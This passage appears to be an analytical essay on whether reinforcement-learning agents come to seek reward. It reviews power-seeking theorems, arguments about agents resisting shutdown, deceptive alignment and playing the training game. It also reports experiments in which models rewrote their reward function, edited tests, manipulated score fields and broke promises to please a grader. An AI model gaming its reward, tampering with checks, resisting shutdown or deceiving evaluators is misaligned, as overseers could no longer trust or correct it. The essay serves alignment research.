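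The theorem compares options by considering every way of reassigning a reward function's values among the final states. If the ten final states, the nine above and "off", all have different values, "off" gets the highest value in a tenth of the reassignments. For a robot that cares only about where it ends up, staying on is optimal in the rest. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time. They conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

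The theorem doesn't require an agent that wants reward. The proof doesn't involve training, and R only assigns numbers to states, so we can read it as a utility function. Turner also said this on AXRP, where he applied the result to learned optimizers.

The argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* does need the policy to be optimal, which is a strong assumption. An optimal policy takes the best route even if no learner would ever find it. An appendix to the paper gives the example of a lottery, where some policy has you buying the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. Similarly, a robot trained with REINFORCE may never discover that it can avoid being switched off, and then the fact that avoiding it is optimal has no effect on what the robot does. The paper acknowledges that learned policies are rarely optimal, but its authors expect the key conclusions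 to generalize.

Turner lost confidence in the work. In a June 2022 thesis, Turner (2022) took the theorems to suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction". The essay on reward came out the next month. Turner and colleagues later revised *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* to say that optimal policies can be "qualitatively divorced from real-world learned policies". In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal post explaining the theorem, calling it beautiful, technically correct and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He has also written that the original paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly".

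That last judgment seems right about how the paper applied its theorem but too harsh on the theorem itself. The paper's mistake was to treat a reward function's optimal policy as a guide to the policy that training on that reward function produces.

In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli try to drop the assumption of optimality. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They show that most settings of such a procedure favour the larger set, and that this tendency is "not unique to reward maximizers". Their main example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. DeepMind's DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the reward. A better learner might be able to explore several rooms, with a key in the first and a sword further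 on. It may learn to stay in the first room if the key carries more reward, and it learns to leave if the two values are swapped, whether or not the trained policy has reward as its goal.

This version applies even to habits. In the robot's 20-step episodes, dodging the supervisor leaves more time for binning trash, but it would also leave more time for dusting shelves or watering plants. Many different rewards would therefore train the same dodge, even in robots with no goals. But Turner and Tadepalli's warning about agents that seek power over the world relies on their further speculation that advanced training will give agents internal goals and that different rewards will instil different ones. The mathematics doesn't support that speculation.

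Thorstad (2024) objects to the theorem in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Much as Turner did, he argues that treating a trained model as the optimal policy confuses what training optimizes with what the model optimizes. The later paper adds an objection to reshuffling an agent's values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We could swap the numbers, but that doesn't make it a matter of luck that he isn't a robber. Likewise, the fact that most reshufflings of an agent's values would make it resist shutdown doesn't show that training could easily have produced one of them.

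This objection is very damaging if we use the theorem as a forecast. The original paper concedes part of it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function and that some reshufflings may be more likely than others. Belrose and Pope found the same flaw in the argument about schemers, and Turner agrees. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* he describes himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers of them.

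Thorstad also proposes replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it counts sheep. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would really do that, we could easily switch them off. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour and can't support the conclusion about shutdown either.

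Filan had found a similar weakness in 2021. In Pac-Man, the result that most reward functions favour staying alive depends on whether the final screen shows how the game went. If every game ends on the same blank "game over" screen, there is only one final state and the preference for survival can disappear. Turner agreed that, in that case, agents who care only about the final state are a bad model of what we expect from intelligent agents. Neither example affects Bostrom's informal argument, which doesn't rely on counting reward functions.

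### Results of the test

| Argument | Needs a reward maximizer | Needs some long-term goal | Needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent seizes its reward channel to collect reward | Yes | | |
| The agent takes control of the channel to protect its values | | Yes | |
| Reinforcement learning cannot give a superintelligence good values | Yes | | |
| Reinforcement learning may give it bad values or habits | | | Yes |
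| Instrumental convergence | | Yes, and for catastrophe one that outweighs the agent's other values | |
| A wrong utility function, pursued to the extreme, is disastrous | | Yes, and the agent has it by construction | |
| A wrong reward function, pursued to the extreme, is disastrous | | Yes, one that training copied from the function | |
| A wrong reward function teaches bad behaviour | | | Yes |
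| The treacherous turn | | Yes | |
| Deceptive alignment | | Yes, and a goal other than the reward | |
| Optimal policies tend to seek power | | Yes, pursued optimally | |
| Retargetable training tends to produce power-seeking | | For plans that training never rehearsed | For behaviour that training rewarded |

Arguments in the reward-maximizer column apply only to the reward robot. Those in the next column apply to the cleaning robot, and most also apply to the reward robot, because reward can be a long-term goal. We need to worry about the habit robot only where the last column has an entry.

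### Where a long-term goal might come from

Only two of the classical arguments in the table need the premise that trained agents maximize reward. However, the premise also gave people a reason to expect trained agents to have long-term goals, since a reward maximizer looks ahead in order to get a high return. Without it, most of the other arguments simply assume that the agent has a long-term goal, and a critic can fairly ask why training wouldn't produce a set of habits instead.

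Turner presses this point and finds the usual answer, that training selects for agents with goals because they score efficiently, too vague to be very convincing.

A better answer is that developers are trying to build such agents. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* described training a capable AI for a very long time, rewarding it for results in many different environments, until it learned to pursue specific outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this might well be dangerous, since developers who train for agency may get it, though doom still didn't seem to him like the default result. Developers now train models to carry out long tasks in a similar way. This could plausibly produce such agents, because an agent trained on long and varied tasks keeps meeting situations for which it has no habit. An agent that can picture the result and plan towards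 it will succeed more often, so the updates strengthen that ability.

People can also give an AI a goal after training. Turner's own list of worries begins with people who turn AIs into autonomous systems and instruct them to complete large projects. A system that tries to complete such a project has a long-term goal for as long as the project lasts.

These replies justify expecting goals that extend about as far into the future as the tasks do. They don't show that an agent will care what happens after its next update, as deceptive alignment requires, or that one goal will outweigh all its scruples. They also make it harder to rule out reward as a goal. Wanting to reach exits or write rhymes is of little use to an agent trained on both mazes and sonnets, but success at either brings reward. Turner conceded in 2022 that, for this reason, training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen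 thoughts about reward, while each task strengthened its own skills only narrowly. The training most likely to produce an agent with long-term goals may therefore also be the most likely to make reward one of them.

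## Whether the premise was a mistake

Whether the premise was a mistake depends on the reasons for it as well as on what trained systems do. Even if long and varied training does make agents want reward, and the forecast that Turner attacked comes true, a writer who thought reinforcement learning agents seek reward by definition was still mistaken, because the definition doesn't imply it. Writers who had good reasons to expect reward maximizers did not make that mistake, even if training never produces one.

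### Why training might favour reward-seekers

Commenting on Turner's essay in 2022, Paul Christiano explained why he expected training to select reward-seeking over time. An AI that understands the world well could try to complete its task, or it could choose whatever actions it expects to bring reward. The two policies usually lead to the same actions, but when they differ, the reward-seeking one scores higher, and gradient descent strengthens whatever scores higher. Christiano granted that a trained policy probably isn't purely optimizing anything.

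Ajeya Cotra made a related case in a report published the same month as Turner's essay. Cotra imagined a company that trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of tasks and rewards it according to human ratings. Raters make predictable mistakes, such as missing well-hidden faults, so Alex would get more reward by doing what it predicts they will like than by always being honest. Cotra called this playing the training game. The argument doesn't require Alex to want reward for its own sake, since it could also have a reason to play the training game if it had some other goal.

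The trash robot gives an idea of how strong this pressure is. Suppose that in each episode the robot acts on one of two motives, wanting the trash in the bin or wanting the reward, and that the supervisor misjudges one room in fifty. Acting for the bin then earns 0.98 on average, while acting for the reward earns 1 because the robot has worked out what the supervisor looks at. Suppose also that each motive has its own weight, α is 0.01, b is the average reward, and the robot initially acts for reward one time in a hundred. If every REINFORCE update equaled its expected value, the robot would be acting for reward half the time after about 270,000 episodes. That would take about 2.5 million episodes if it initially acted for reward one time in a thousand, and would never happen if it initially never acted for reward.

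So a small flaw in the reward is enough, given time. This reasoning doesn't depend on language models, so a writer in 2005 or 2014 could have used it to support the premise.

### Limited exploration and rival goals

One reply is that an agent doesn't try everything during training, so training may never reward it for thinking about reward. A commenter pointed out to Christiano that an agent that explored perfectly would have to try dropping an anvil on its head. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration would teach an agent to want the task instead of the reward only if the two agreed perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

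The commenter replied that the order of events matters. Early on, an agent gets reward when it does the task, so it may come to want the task done, the reward, or both. If it mostly wants the task done, then by the time it is clever enough to notice the rooms that the supervisor misjudges, it may also be clever enough to avoid them to keep its values from changing, as Turner's robot does with the button. Christiano's argument assumes that the agent does nothing to influence its own training.

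This dispute probably has no general answer, because the answer depends on how often getting reward differs from doing the task, how early the agent starts to think about reward, and how long training lasts, all of which vary between training runs.

Another reply is that many goals besides reward would earn an agent just as much reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops this point while still treating reward-seeking as a serious possibility. The classic reward-seeker wants high reward in the current episode, while another agent might care only about the reward that follows its current action. These two agents behave identically when the reward comes once, at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models. The post also describes an "influence-seeker", which wants training to preserve it and developers to deploy it,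 even if that means getting less reward.

Some of these agents would behave differently if the door to the button were open. A robot that wants immediate reward would press the button even if the supervisor would scrap it the next day, while an influence-seeker would leave the button alone. During training, when the door was locked, both put the trash in the bin and earned the same reward.

Redwood Research calls all these agents fitness-seekers and thinks they are plausible for the same reasons. Each has a simple goal that applies in every context, and none has to reason, as a deceptively aligned model does, that good behaviour serves some more distant end. That reasoning never changes what the model does during training, so it might disappear, much as Christiano suspected in 2018 that a smaller circuit could leave it out. If this is right, Christiano's 2022 argument supports all of these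 motives, and the premise that trained agents will maximize reward singles out one of them without justification.

### Planners, and networks that learn to plan

Gwern Branwen objected that planning systems such as AlphaZero do aim at reward. Turner replied that his essay was about policy-gradient methods. He added that a system aims at reward only if most of its skill comes from search that uses the reward itself, and that this isn't true of AlphaZero.

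Branwen had a better argument, which is that a training method that does no planning can produce a network that plans. In a simple example with two levers, only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs, trained by REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If the experimenter then freezes the weights and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one. A second network has a memory, receives its past rewards as an input, and is trained while the reward occasionally switches levers. Even with its weights frozen, this network might pull the wrong lever five times after a switch and then change over, because it has learned to treat missing rewards as evidence that the reward has moved.

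The second network passes a version of the test in which the button and the lever are across the room. The policy in the REINFORCE formula never takes reward as an input, but this result shows that we can't conclude from the formula that the trained policy won't pursue reward. The result also supports Bostrom, whose passage was about systems with good models of the world.

The example still favours Branwen's argument. The network receives its rewards as input, and a task with two levers gives it nothing else to pursue. A language model usually doesn't receive its reward as input and has to infer from the task what the grader will check. Branwen also accepted that the reverse can happen, since training can reduce a planner to a simple rule such as "switch after five failures", and concluded that there is no sharp distinction between the two kinds of system.

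### What varied training favours

A network that must repeatedly find which lever gives reward benefits more from tracking reward than a network that has only one lever to learn. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, builds a mathematical toy model around the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start out arbitrarily rare and still dominate after training, provided the training is diverse enough. On a log-log plot, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and the cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

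The trash robot gives a version simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose it has K kinds of chore. In each one it can follow a habit that works only for that chore, act on the thought of reward, or fail. Let h be the weight of each habit, and let v be the weight of the thought of reward, which all the chores share. Within a chore, the average REINFORCE updates to h and v are in the ratio exp(h) to exp(v). But in one round of chores each habit gets a single update, while the thought of reward gets K of them, so

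dv/dh = K × exp(v − h)

So exp(−v) − K × exp(−h) stays constant throughout training. If the constant is positive, the robot eventually follows its habits, and if it is negative, the robot eventually acts for reward. The outcome changes when K equals the starting value of exp(h − v), which is the starting probability of a habit divided by that of the thought of reward. A robot that starts out 100 times more likely to follow a habit than to act for reward will therefore end up acting for reward if it trains long enough on more than 100 kinds of chore. If the thought of reward starts out half as likely, the robot needs twice as many chores, which gives the straight line.

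A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also carries over from one environment to another, yet it isn't reward-seeking. This objection seriously limits the argument. Suppose the robot also wants to do whatever the supervisor asked. That motive is useful in every chore too, so it also gets K updates a round, and K gives neither motive an advantage over the other. Whichever motive starts ahead pulls further ahead. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, describes such "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Variety in the chores favours general motives over narrow ones, but favouring reward-seeking over obedience requires flaws in the reward, as in Christiano's argument.

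In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training, which they checked on real training runs. They want such measurements to give researchers a common way to compare and test arguments about why traits spread. So far, those arguments have mostly been qualitative.

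The toy models track how training strengthens or weakens particular computations, as Turner had asked theorists to do. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a definition of such a computation from earlier work on which AI motives training selects. The definition's example, a routine for grabbing trash, comes from Turner's 2022 essay. So people now argue that reward-seeking is likely using the terms Turner used to dispute that.

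### Turner's revisions

In December 2025, Turner withdrew one of the original arguments. Turner had reasoned in 2022 that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began to want it early in training, when it wouldn't yet know what reward was. People, for example, come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner admitted not having understood language models well enough to see this.

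For this reason and two others, Turner now considers reward maximization more likely than he did in 2022. Models may learn from their training data that clever AIs stereotypically chase reward, and then act that way. Models are also easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer who wanted a reward maximizer could probably get one by instructing a model to maximize reward.

Turner denied, however, that the "reward hacking" of recent models had refuted the essay. Since 2016 researchers have used that term both for seeking the reward signal itself and for finding unintended solutions, such as writing a program that returns memorized answers to its tests. Turner called what we have seen "basically pure specification gaming". The distinction is sound, but specification gaming is a behaviour, and an agent might do it because it wants reward. Turner also wrote that nobody can yet test reliably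 why an AI acted as it did. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be speaking loosely, imitating what it has read, pursuing reward as a means, or wanting it for its own sake. If so, we can't tell from the behaviour we have seen whether these models are reward maximizers.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and has described what would disprove this. A published result would have to show a system that, when it must choose between doing the task and getting more reward, chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time and in diverse contexts. The preference would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns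 it. This last condition is stricter than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, because an agent that prefers reward to the task could simply produce work that a careless grader scores highly.

A further prediction is that the preference comes from stereotypes about AI. To refute it, researchers would also have to show that the preference has another cause, for example by finding it in a model trained on no text about AI. The cause matters for judging the early writers. If models seek reward because they were trained on text that describes AIs as seeking reward, a writer who forecast this behavior may have helped cause it, for reasons unrelated to the argument behind the forecast.

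### Experiments on language models

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead Claude gradually to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. Turner took this as a successful prediction, and it counts against the idea that any model trained on rewards will seize them at the first opportunity. As Turner acknowledged, the result is weaker evidence about subtler forms of reward-seeking, because an agent can choose its actions for their reward without changing the reward function.

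Later models have behaved worse in some settings. According to *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), language models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts, including manipulating an exposed score field, sometimes with no drop in their normal performance score. Changing the score is small-scale wireheading, but a model that came across the trick in training and kept repeating it would be like the robot that pressed the button by accident and formed a habit.

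To tell a habit from a motive, we have to move the source of reward and let the agent know. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did something close to this at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. They made two copies of a model and trained each on some 9,000 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. Both then solved the same programming problems, and the researchers calculated

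gap = R(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − R(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

where R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers set two parties against each other because, in earlier trials with one party, models assumed that everyone else shared its preference.

They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models cheated by editing the tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in one, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 in the other, up from 2.

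The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early version to the late one. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the others. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law. If the later versions had just absorbed the documents better, those gaps would have widened too, so better absorption doesn't easily explain the result.

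Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and 9 percent of the time when they described the reverse. The early version broke its promise 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

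The late version gave up honesty for results when it thought the grader wanted results, and usually did the reverse when it thought the grader wanted honesty. This is hard to explain as a habit or a simple wish to finish tasks. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Bronson Schoen, one of the researchers, has said that Anthropic found similar behaviour in a version of Claude that learned to cheat in realistic environments and had no additional safety training.

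### Pleasing a grader and wanting reward

A model may follow the grader without wanting reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition explicitly covers both a model that values the grader's approval as an end and one that seeks it to protect some other goal. A deceptively aligned o3 would also have kept or broken its promise depending on what it thought the grader wanted. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training can teach a model to act on its beliefs about reward, but it doesn't show which of the two motives the model has.

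Evidence from inside a model has the same limit. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of the grader, and that steering against this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So the model was earning some of its reward by keeping track of the grader. Turner's picture of an agent that thinks only about the trash doesn't fit this model well, but keeping track of a grader is useful to an agent with almost any goal.

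An agent that prefers reward itself should choose reward over the task when it can't have both. When a user asked one late version of o3 for a random odd number, a stray block of data described a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example by hand, and the model was still trying to satisfy a grader, not tampering with the reward signal. In their tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 aimed their final action at satisfying the grader in 39 to 42 percent of cases. That is too often to dismiss, though well below Turner's 70 percent.

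Redwood Research describes a more direct method, the "honest test". Developers give an AI real control over its own training inside a sealed container, tell it the truth about the situation, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An agent that wants only its current reward should set it to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker, or a model protecting a longer-term goal, should leave it alone.

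The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and recent models are suspicious. Højmark and colleagues saw models treat a stated grader preference as a trap. The models sided with the users or the developers because they thought the evaluators wanted that. A model that does this may be seeking reward even though it appears not to be.
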